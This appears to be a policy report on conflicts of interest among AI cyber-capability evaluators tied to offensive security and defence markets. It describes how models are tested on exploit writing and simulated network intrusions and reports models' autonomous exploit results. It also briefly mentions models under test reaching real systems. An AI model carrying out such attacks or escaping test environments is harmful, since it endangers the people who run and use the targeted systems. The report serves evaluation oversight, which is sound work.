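# Conflicts of interest among AI capability evaluators with ties to the offensive cyber and defense industries

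## What capability evaluators do and how they can be tied to offensive markets

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or designing a pathogen. The model's developer runs many of these tests itself. Evaluators are outside companies, nonprofits, government bodies or individuals that run or review them. Much of the work concerns cyberattacks, and people who are good at testing a model's ability to carry them out have often learned by attacking computers, either for owners who wanted their defenses checked or for governments that wanted access. Anyone choosing an evaluator therefore needs to know what else it sells and who its customers are.

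### One test, from task to decision

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September 2026, describes a test named Sandbox Bench. The model gets the source code of a piece of software and an isolated copy to attack. It must break through the software's protections to reach a secret called a flag. The 22 targets are five runtimes (programs that execute other code), fourteen parsers (programs that read files) and three egress proxies (gateways that control what leaves a network). All but one of the flaws are zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Astra succeeded on 10 targets, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on one.

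OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, defines in words the capability level at which the company has said it will act. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits (code that takes advantage of previously unknown flaws) of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The framework does not specify how many flags would meet this threshold. OpenAI notes that its own security does not depend on software of the kind in Sandbox Bench, because further layers of protection contain it.

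OpenAI's security experts ran a different test. They set Astra to work on a browser and an operating-system kernel, both widely deployed, and supervised it but were not allowed to give it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then determined that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Against the operating system, Astra needed 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

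Irregular, a security firm that also develops defenses, tested the model separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier model, and did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, because of this, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and at first planned to open advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers.

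OpenAI's hardened browser is hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding unless the two meant different things by "hardened". Outsiders cannot check, because both are withholding product names while maintainers fix the flaws. The word also has no settled meaning. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, finds limited consensus on what counts as best-practice security. It also lists as an open question how much evidence it takes to show that a model has crossed a threshold, so someone has to judge. In Astra's case the developer took the more alarming reading of mixed evidence, but a different judge could have defended a different answer from the same scores, and an outside interest could influence that choice.

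### Capture-the-flag exercises and simulated networks

Sandbox Bench belongs to a format called capture the flag (CTF), which evaluators borrowed from hacking contests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses it extensively. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives two reasons: CTFs can cover many skills and levels of difficulty, and a computer can score them because the model either has the flag or does not. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had a 73% success rate on expert-level CTFs, which no model could complete before April 2025.

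Most CTFs test a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. To test longer attacks, evaluators build cyber ranges, simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses leading from a first foothold to a final goal. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnets. The attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected database in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as falling into nine milestones, so a model earns credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview finished the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of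 10.

Neither format measures danger directly. AISI's ranges have no defenders trying to remove the attacker, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study for the nonprofit research organization RAND, argues that relevant tests probably now need active defenders, but warns that such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill.

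It is not obvious whether CTFs overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* points out that models often complete single tasks but fail to string them together, and concludes that task-only tests "underestimate operational risk". That premise seems to support the opposite conclusion, because a model that can do the individual tasks but can't combine them will look more dangerous on a task-only test than it is.

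### Who runs the tests and who relies on them

Astra's case includes three kinds of tester: the developer, a private firm, and a nonprofit, SecureBio, which tested the model's biological abilities. Governments are the fourth kind. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models separately and sometimes together. In 2026, they jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.

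These categories overlap in practice. AISI has published work done with Irregular, and it thanks SpecterOps, which sells offensive security services, for designing and building the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks. A funder that trusts a government result may therefore also be trusting a contractor's design. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found a similar split of roles in three joint exercises by government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while other members contributed tasks or annotation. The paper defines independent evaluation partly as freedom from undue influence by the developer or by whoever supplies the computing and access. That definition omits the evaluator's other customers, who may be the most important ones in cybersecurity.

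Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Governments use them to prepare for risks, and increasingly want to base rules on them. CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that the White House had given the leading developers a preview of a framework for evaluating models before release. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

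### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a second interest that could influence, or reasonably seem to influence, a professional judgment. Whether someone has one depends on their position, not on the quality of their work, so a person with a serious conflict can still do scrupulous work.

A conflict is actual when the second interest bears on a judgment the person is making now, as when a firm rates a model's hacking ability while negotiating to sell a defense ministry an attack tool built on that model. A conflict is potential when the interest does not affect a current judgment but a foreseeable event would change that. The same firm would have a potential conflict if it had no such deal but planned to bid for one next year. A conflict is perceived when a reasonable outsider would suspect an influence, whether or not there is one. A tester who left an intelligence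 agency ten years ago and has no remaining financial ties or contacts there might be in that position.

A perceived conflict of interest can weaken a test result in a political argument even if no interested buyer has paid the evaluator. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk.

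US procurement law uses the term "organizational conflict of interest" for a conflict that arises from a contractor's other business rather than from one person's finances. Most of the ties discussed here are of this kind. Using an outside evaluator removes the developer's own stake in the result, but the evaluator's other business can still create a conflict. AISI's 2024 statement that outside evaluation supports public confidence by "eliminating real or perceived conflicts or biases" is therefore too hopeful.

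### The offensive market

The offensive market consists of buyers and sellers of tools, services or knowledge for attacking computer systems. It runs from ordinary consulting to espionage.

Penetration testing is at the ordinary end of the offensive market. A system's owner pays a firm to break in, within agreed limits, and explain how it did so. The firm uses an attacker's skills for a mostly defensive purpose. Grouping these firms with spyware vendors causes confusion, including in diplomacy. The Record reported criticism of the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative to curb abuse of intrusion tools, on the grounds that industry participants such as NCC Group do not sell the services that cause concern.

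An exploit seller needs the owner of the system to stay ignorant, because a fix destroys the value of the goods. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, gives the fullest account of this trade, based on interviews with about thirty people. An exploit for a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work, and income arrives in windfalls. One former White House cyber official told her that a researcher might sell a good flaw for $100,000 and that the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. Much of the markup goes to middlemen. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* distinguishes brokers, who usually buy and sell single components, from resellers, who bundle finished products with training and support. Sellers also struggle to find buyers unless they have recently hired someone from a government that buys, so an official past has commercial value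 here. (Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and DeSombre Bernsen discloses that many are colleagues and that one is her husband, who manages a US military research program mentioned in the text. In so closed a trade it would be hard to find a well-informed author without ties.)

Other companies combine exploits with malicious software and sell the result as a working intrusion tool, or sell access to a target as a service. The UK government's *Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) calls this part of the market commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. About 100 countries have bought them, according to UK intelligence figures in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), while 27 have signed the voluntary code. Signing does not require states to give up these tools, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial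 Cyber Intrusion* quotes a description of them as "an essential part of many countries' toolkits" against serious crime and security threats.

Any of these ties can involve military and intelligence contracts. DeSombre Bernsen found that many of the large firms that sell offensive capabilities to the US government also sell it other software or weapons. These firms subcontract work to boutique firms and individual researchers, and many of their employees came from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Some contracts are for exploits, some for a year's access to everything a company finds, and some for extra staff on government research teams. A small firm's client list may therefore include a contractor but not the agency that ultimately receives the work.

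### Why evaluators need attackers' skills

Barring anyone with a tie to this market would be simple, but it would make the tests worse. In the Astra tests, it took people who understand browser exploitation to see that the first successful attack had been on a build without its full protections. Astra scored 100% on another test, ExploitBench, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and got in by recalling a different known one. OpenAI therefore treats the perfect score as possibly inflated. Irregular reports that one of its browser attacks worked with a protective layer switched off, and that a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past that layer. A tester without experience in exploitation could easily have reported each of these results as a plain success.

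People with these skills are scarce. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees guessed that thousands of people worldwide can find and exploit zero-days, and that only the low hundreds could learn to do it well. Defensive companies and offensive vendors both recruit from hacking contests and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Most researchers leave exploit work within a decade for less risky security work, and evaluation is a natural next step. Government ties can also help evaluators. AISI notes that working out how a model could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about attackers.

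Evaluators need people who have done offensive work, but it doesn't follow that those people must keep their outside contracts while they test, or that they should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most of their skill comes from past employment, while a current contract mainly adds a conflict of interest. The best reply is that exploit skills go stale quickly, so someone still practicing will know things that a person who stopped five years ago does not. That is probably true, and it means a strict rule would exclude some useful expertise, but not enough to make the rule impractical.

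### Pressure in two directions

A tie to the offensive market can push an evaluation result up or down. A company that sells defenses gains when its test shows that a model is dangerous, while one that sells attack expertise gains from showing how demanding its tests are. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page, offers large simulated networks alongside the firm's offensive services and tells customers that traditional CTFs favor AI's strengths. AISI, which has nothing to sell, also thinks CTFs miss what matters in a long attack, so SpecterOps' claim may well be correct, but the firm still has a commercial interest in making it.

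Evaluators can also face the opposite pressure, to find less danger. One source is the client. A Critical finding delayed OpenAI and restricted its product, so an evaluator that hopes for repeat business from a developer may be reluctant to report one. The second source is a buyer who wants the capability. Astra's 41 hours on the browser and the six to eighteen months that people may need for an exploit don't measure the same thing, but the gap suggests that such a model might be valuable to an agency that buys exploits. If a finding of danger would put the model behind safeguards, an evaluator that sells to that agency has a reason to find less danger. But if the agency has its own privileged access, it might prefer that everyone else be restricted, which would give the evaluator a reason to find more.

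One firm can face several of these pressures at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. They could shift a result without anyone falsifying a number, because scores depend on test conditions. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt on its ranges, and performance was still rising at that limit. A smaller token budget would have lowered the score, and active defenders probably would have too. An evaluator could have honestly reported either result.

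## Finding and classifying an evaluator's ties

An evaluator's report often shows no sign of an outside interest, so a funder or AI safety institute has to investigate the evaluator's other business and do much of that work itself.

A dispute over a health-insurance contract shows the risk of letting a firm describe its own conflict of interest. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) hears bid protests, which are complaints that a federal agency awarded a contract improperly. In GAO's *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995), the office that ran health insurance for military families had hired a consultancy, Lewin-VHI, to help judge bids for a contract worth more than $2.5 billion. The winning bidder planned to give about $183 million of the work to a sister company of Lewin-VHI. The sister companies submitted a plan that described the conflict and how they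 would contain it, and the office approved it without checking the facts. The plan left out the $183 million and the fact that three of the companies' four directors were the same people. It also stated that the companies shared no officers, although they had the same corporate secretary. GAO found no intent to mislead, but it held that letting a firm decide how to describe its own conflict is unreasonable, "regardless of the capabilities and integrity of that firm", and recommended ending the contract.

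### Listing the ties

The evaluator first provides a signed list of ties, which should cover the firm, its parent and sister companies, and any subcontractor that will work on the test. Federal News Network's *Why bidders for federal contracts need to deal with conflicts of interest* describes a dispute over a US Medicare agency contract in which the award failed because of a subcontractor's conflict. The funder then checks the list against public records and asks about any gaps.

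The funder first needs the share of the evaluator's revenue that comes from each developer, each defense or intelligence body, and each company that resells to them. Private firms rarely publish this. UK companies file accounts at Companies House, the public register, but these usually give total revenue without naming customers. Government contracts are easier to find, through the UK's Find a Tender service or the US database USAspending. One Find a Tender notice covers a Ministry of Defence contract for red-teaming (authorized attacks to test defenses), priced at £117,239 before tax and running from 13 February to 31 March 2026. It requires offensive cyber qualifications or equivalent skills, security-cleared technical staff, and defense industry experience within the last five years, so a firm that wants such work has to maintain its defense ties. Classified contracts won't appear in these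 databases, and neither will many of the subcontracts through which exploits reach governments.

Most pending contracts do not appear in any register, so the evaluator has to declare its current bids and negotiations and promise to update the list if they change during the test.

Companies House lists anyone who controls more than a quarter of a UK company. Funding announcements usually name the lead investors but seldom give the size of their stakes. A funder should ask what stakes and board seats investors hold in the evaluator, and find out what else the main investors own, since one of them may also have money in the developer.

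Staff work histories are scattered across company biographies, professional networking profiles, conference pages and interviews. The relevant staff are those who will design the test and sign the findings, and they may not be the founders whom journalists profile.

Security clearances and remaining ties to former employers are the hardest entries to check, because most of the facts can come only from the evaluator. A clearance usually depends on a sponsoring employer or agency, so an evaluator whose living depends on one has some reason to keep the sponsor content. Holding a clearance is not in itself a conflict, and a tester may need one to see information about real attackers. The ties to ask about include secrecy agreements, military reserve service, and shares or deferred pay from an old job. A former intelligence officer may be unable to describe a secrecy duty in detail but can usually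 say whether it would prevent them from reporting a test finding.

Side products are whatever else the firm sells, especially anything whose sales a test result could affect. The firm's own website is the obvious place to look for them, but its partners' websites can be more revealing, as they were for Faculty, the consultancy discussed below.

### The three classes of organizational conflict

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, covers organizational conflicts of interest in Subpart 9.5. Its definition, quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025), includes a contractor that may be unable to give impartial advice, whose objectivity "is or might be otherwise impaired", or that has an unfair competitive advantage. In the 1995 decision, GAO sorted the situations in Subpart 9.5 and in its earlier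 protest decisions into three classes. Congress named the same three in a December 2022 law, according to Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*. These rules do not bind a private funder or a British institute, but the classes are still useful because different conflicts need different treatment.

Biased ground rules arise when a firm helps write the specification for a contract and could skew the competition in its own favour, whether or not it means to. An evaluator is in the same position when it writes the scenarios, scoring rules or thresholds that will later decide which evaluators get work or which products sell. Suppose a firm that sells simulated networks tells an institute that tests are valid only on simulated networks. The advice may be right, but the institute should check it with someone else. This kind of conflict is worth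 checking for at SpecterOps, which helped build AISI's ranges and sells ranges to others.

Impaired objectivity arises when a firm has to judge its own work, or the work of someone it has a relationship with. An evaluator is in this position when the developer is its customer or investor, or when another customer wants the model released or restricted. Selling a defense against the danger being measured can have the same effect, because finding the danger could bring the evaluator business. In a case before GAO, a US health agency had at first barred twelve existing Medicare contractors from bidding for new work because of a similar concern, that they could steer business from one contract to the other.

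In the 1995 case, the office had relied on a wall between the two sister companies' staff and on the absence of any bonus tied to the outcome. GAO called such a wall "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity because the conflict belonged to the organization rather than to the individuals doing the work. It also held that once the facts establish a conflict, nobody has to prove that it changed the result. A funder should adopt the same presumption, since proof of skewed judgment will almost never be available.

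GAO considered how much money was at stake, how large a role Lewin-VHI had played, and how subjective the evaluation was, rather than treating every such conflict as disqualifying. Subjectivity matters a great deal in AI testing, because an evaluator has little room to bias the result once a capture-the-flag test is running, but much more when deciding whether the scores mean that the model has crossed a threshold.

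Unequal access to information arises when a firm learns something nonpublic under one contract that helps it win another. GAO noted that this class of conflict involves no question of bias, and an information barrier between teams may solve it. Evaluators learn what unreleased models can do, how their safeguards work and sometimes which software flaws the models have found. The procurement version of this class is too narrow for evaluators because it is meant to protect rival bidders. If an evaluator with an exploit-selling arm learns of a zero-day, the software's users are at risk.

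These rules may soon move. A January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register would put them in a new FAR Subpart 3.12, to carry out the 2022 law. Congress passed that law after an outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their regulator at the same time, as Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* recounts. The government left the proposal out when it rewrote Part 3 of the FAR in 2025, but Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* reports that a separate rulemaking will deal with it. The agencies dropped an earlier attempt at reform ten years after it began in 2011. In April 2026, SamSearch's commercial guide *FAR 9.5* still listed the old subpart. A funder's contract should therefore define the three classes itself rather than cite a subpart number that could soon be out of date.

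The outcomes of recent bid protests have depended largely on whether the buyer investigated a possible conflict of interest. Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* describes how GAO upheld a protest in November 2025 over a $1.8 million accounting contract because the Federal Election Commission had not properly investigated or documented a possible conflict. Inside Government Contracts stresses that contracting officers have considerable discretion when they do investigate. Funders would do well to keep a dated record of what they asked, what they checked and why they were satisfied.

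### Irregular

Irregular, one of the firms that tested GPT-6 Astra, is a good practice case because much about it is public and readers may be tempted to guess the rest. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023, and it formerly traded as Pattern Labs. Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's models* reports that both men have backgrounds in Israel's elite technology units, including Units 81 and 8200. Unit 8200 gathers signals intelligence, and Unit 81 develops technology for military intelligence. The article does not specify who served in which unit, when, or in what job. An earlier profile, Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, covers Lahav's time at IBM and Nevo's at Google Research but does not mention the units, so a funder who read only that profile would have missed them.

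The company's links to developers are much better documented. The founders told Calcalist that they earn revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kovacs's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* also lists Google among the companies Irregular works with. Calcalist reports that Irregular became profitable during 2025, after several large contracts with AI labs. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* names the UK government as a partner in vetting the cyber capabilities of models. In September 2025 the company, which then had 25 employees, announced about $80 million in funding. Sequoia invested $30 million in a first round. Redpoint, Swish Ventures and several individuals, including Assaf Rappaport, a co-founder of the security company Wiz, joined a second round of about $50 million.

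None of these accounts describes Irregular selling exploits or intrusion tools, or names an intelligence agency as a customer. The company does advertise "nation-state cyber security expertise", and its tests include having models evade antivirus software and carry out attacks on their own. But testing whether a model can attack is different from selling attacks, so this evidence doesn't support calling Irregular a seller of offensive tools. The accounts also omit revenue by customer, the investors' stakes and whether the founders have any continuing duties to the Israeli military.

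The clearest conflict is therefore commercial. Irregular earns money from developers whose models it assesses, and it builds defenses against the dangers it looks for. The founders' military service is more striking but is weak evidence of a current interest. Nevo's old job at Google is probably just as relevant, because Irregular works with Google. The developers seem to depend on Irregular too. Three of them disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models under test reached real systems, and according to Calcalist, none of the three had announced a change in its relationship with the company.

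### Faculty and Accenture

Faculty, a London AI consultancy, has a documented defense business and has also done evaluation work. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* reports that Faculty has carried out tests for the UK institute since 2023 and has at least £26.6 million in government contracts. *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025) based its account of Faculty's drone work on a statement from its partner Hadean, a military simulation company. Hadean (2023) announced that the two companies would work on "subject identification, tracking object movement, and exploring autonomous swarming", and cited Faculty's experience of putting AI models onto drones.

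Army Recognition's *How UK Government Relies on Private Sector to Develop AI Technologies* uses "target identification" where the original wording was "subject identification", which makes the work sound much more like weapons work. Jolly reported in the Guardian only that the newspaper understood the work with Hadean did not include targeting. When asked whether it was working on drones capable of lethal force, Faculty cited confidentiality and did not answer. In cases like this, a funder should check the original wording and ask the firm the unanswered questions directly.

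Faculty AI's defense unit had grown from nothing to about 70 people in four years, according to *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (Coulter, 2025). The article describes this as more than a fifth of the company, but it also gives the workforce as 400, which would make the share 17.5%. Headcount does not show how much revenue the unit brings in. Employees can opt out of defense work, and dozens might do so. Letting them opt out respects their consciences, but on GAO's reasoning it does nothing about a conflict that belongs to the whole firm.

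In January 2026 the consultancy Accenture announced that it would buy Faculty. *Accenture acquires Faculty to build out its AI offence* (Lunden, 2026) reports that both companies supply the UK Ministry of Defence. Faculty's defense work includes electronic warfare, and Accenture's includes information-warfare platforms, battle management systems and back-office services. This work makes both companies defense suppliers, but it does not show that either sells tools for breaking into computers.

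Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Faculty would lead a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. GAO treats a firm and its affiliates as one for questions of objectivity, so a funder looking at the team has to count Accenture's ties along with Faculty's, and there are a lot of them:

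- Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports.
- Under a commercial deal that Anthropic (2025) announced nine months earlier, the two companies formed a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude.
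- Accenture advertises Cyber.AI, a security product that it launched together with Anthropic.
- Accenture struck a similar partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, days before the Anthropic deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Hadean's announcement describes Faculty as OpenAI's first implementation partner.

For a test of Claude's hacking ability, Cyber.AI matters more than the battle management systems. A finding that led Anthropic to restrict Claude's cyber skills might hurt a product it sells with Accenture, although a frightening result might also help to sell it. Anthropic's announcement acknowledges part of the problem, which is that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and Stanciuc reports that the company thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources. Kalkar, Chowdhury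 and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that developers control the terms of outside evaluation whether they invite evaluators in or pay them. If they are right, the OpenAI partnership gives Accenture a second developer to keep happy rather than offsetting its tie to Anthropic.

### Sellers of automated attack testing

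Some companies, such as RunSybil, sell AI agents that break into customers' software to find its weaknesses. The people who build these products understand both AI models and hacking, so they are natural candidates for evaluation work. *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire* (Goldman, 2026) describes the company's agent as running penetration tests on live applications without a human in the loop. One founder was OpenAI's first security research hire, and the other led offensive security teams at Meta. Khosla Ventures, whose founder invested early in OpenAI, led a $40 million funding round in March 2026, and a fund run by Anthropic and Menlo Ventures also took part. RunSybil's customers include the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab.

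Goldman describes RunSybil testing companies' software but doesn't mention it evaluating models for developers. If a company like this did evaluate models, it would have a conflict of interest that an ordinary penetration tester doesn't, because a report that AI models are good at hacking would also advertise its product. It might also want to keep its access to the models behind the product, and so prefer that developers not restrict them. A company with investors linked to both Anthropic and OpenAI would also have trouble finding a leading American model to test in which none of its backers had an interest.

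### Government institutes

AISI and CAISI have no shareholders and don't depend on sales, so searching their revenue and ownership for ties turns up little. Their ties are to partner agencies, some of which may want to use the capabilities the institutes test for.

AISI's ties to British intelligence and defense are on the public record. AISI stated in 2026 that its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was formerly Chief AI Officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. It also listed national security leaders on its advisory board and people from the national security community among its staff. In a statement to Parliament, the government named the defense ministry's science laboratory and the national security community as partners, and promised to build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory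 for AI Security Research* lists both AISI and GCHQ as partners in that laboratory. Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead* reports that a minister announcing the laboratory spoke of AI's potential to help intelligence agencies "collect, analyse, and produce more useful intelligence", so at least one of AISI's partners has a use for AI beyond protecting people from it.

None of this shows that GCHQ sees AISI's unpublished results or uses them in operations. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interprets the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that the government is turning towards using advanced AI in defense. That may be right, but the partnership alone can't establish it, because AISI needs someone to tell it whether a model's advice on chemical weapons would work, and a defense laboratory is an obvious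 place to ask.

CAISI's ties are less clear from the outside. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, said in May that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, some of which can happen in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, provides feedback. Whether this links CAISI to the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Pentagon's cyber forces depends on who those evaluators and experts are, and a funder that relies on CAISI's results should ask who they are. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* mentions recent Pentagon deals with big technology firms alongside CAISI's agreements, but those deals are ties between the Pentagon and the firms, not evidence about CAISI.

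Unequal access is the most obvious concern with institutes. An agency that helps test an unrestricted model learns early what the model can do and perhaps which software it can break. An institute could also be less objective if its partners are keen to use the model it is judging. NIST's announcement lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements, so CAISI's role goes beyond assessing safety.

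### Grading a tie

A tie's grade should depend most on how closely the tie relates to the question being tested. Faculty's drone work matters little for a test of whether a model can write browser exploits, but it would be directly relevant to a test of whether a model could help guide a weapon. The funder should then adjust the grade for the tie's size and recency. If a date or revenue share is missing, the funder should ask the evaluator for it before grading the tie.

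No rule sets exact cut-offs for size, but the 1995 decision gives some idea of scale. An earlier conflict in the same procurement involved 0.06% of one bidder's price, and GAO described it as trivial. GAO found the conflict created by the $183 million subcontract, about 7% of the estimated contract value, impossible to remedy. Those percentages are shares of a contract rather than of a firm's revenue, so the 1% and 5% cut-offs below are only a starting point. The five-year cut-off is also a judgment.

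By this standard, Irregular's income from the developers it tests is probably a serious tie, because each large customer likely supplies more than 5% of its revenue. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is serious because the two companies have a joint product, regardless of how much of Accenture's revenue the partnership supplies. The military service of Irregular's founders would be a minor tie if it ended long ago and left them with no continuing duties, but a moderate one if they still have a duty of secrecy.

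| Type of tie | Minor | Moderate | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and pending contracts | Under 1% of revenue, or ended over five years ago; unrelated to the test | 1–5% of revenue, or ended within five years; same field as the test | Over 5% of revenue, current or under negotiation; paid by the developer tested or by a buyer that wants the capability |
| Owners and investors | Stake under 1%, no board seat; no interest in AI developers or attack tools | Stake of 1–5%; owner also backs a rival developer or a security firm | Stake over 5% or a board seat, held now; owner is the developer, one of its main backers or an offensive buyer |
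| Staff history, clearances and duties | Job ended over five years ago and left no duties; person does not decide findings | Job ended within five years, or a clearance or secrecy duty continues; person works on the test | Current duty, reserve role or job offer from a body with a stake in the result; person decides findings |
| Side products | Small or discontinued product in another field | Current product in the same field; result unlikely to affect sales | Current product built on the model tested, or one whose sales depend on the danger measured |
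| Partner agencies of an institute | Occasional general advice | Regular supply of staff or threat information; no access to unpublished results | Current part in the test or sight of unpublished results; agency also runs offensive operations |

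## Applying the independence rules that exist for AI evaluators

Evaluators have published independence rules for themselves, and OpenAI has agreed on terms with four outside groups. A funder could adopt one of these sets of rules unchanged. But nearly all of the rules concern an evaluator's ties to AI developers, so they mostly don't cover military and intelligence customers.

To see the gap, suppose an AI safety institute pays a firm to test whether AI models can write exploits. The firm owns no shares in the models' developer, takes no money from it, and shares no staff with it or its rivals. But 60% of the firm's revenue comes from a military cyber command that buys its exploits, and that contract is up for renewal next year. By the grading table above, this is a serious tie. A good independence rule should at least require the firm to disclose it.

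### AEF-1

The main standard is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organizations. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs the Forum, and its *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, by one of the standard's critics (Bak-Coleman, 2026), quotes its main clauses on conflicts of interest.

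Section 2.2 requires the evaluator to be able to state that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The system provider is the developer, so the clause doesn't cover a military customer. It also rules out only control, and a customer that supplies 60% of a firm's revenue can have a lot of influence without owning a share or holding a board seat. The invented firm might therefore pass even if the clause covered every customer.

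SecureBio's payment practices are a useful guide because it helped develop AEF-1 and has published an account of how it meets the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, does other assessments without payment, and discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a reassuring finding, but an evaluator may still hope for repeat business, and the rule doesn't cover money the evaluator earns elsewhere.

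Section 2.4, on disclosure, is much broader. The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and the clause doesn't limit whose interests count. Among the narrower prompts that follow, one requires disclosure of any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and another asks whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

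The prompts probably matter more in practice than the general clause, because people filling in a form tend to answer the questions on it. A tester at the hypothetical firm could spend every Friday writing exploits for the cyber command and still truthfully answer no to the question about simultaneous work.

SecureBio's account also covers the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods and write its own conclusions. This freedom protects a test from the developer's interference, but not from an evaluator that favors its best customer without being pressured to.

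The Forum's members are evaluators, so in AEF-1 they wrote a standard that they have to meet. GAO would recognize this as a risk of biased ground rules. AEF-1 may still be sound, and its title describes only minimum conditions, but a funder shouldn't treat a completed checklist as proof of independence.

### Policies at METR and SecureBio

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test from the conflict-of-interest policy of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR's staff write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published all of this. The test does not depend on a list of forbidden ties.

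This test is better than a checklist in two ways. It can cover ties that nobody thought of when writing the policy, and it takes account of what the conflicted person did, so someone who fixed a script is treated differently from someone who wrote the conclusions. Few reasonable people would trust the hypothetical firm's exploit tests just as much after learning about the cyber command.

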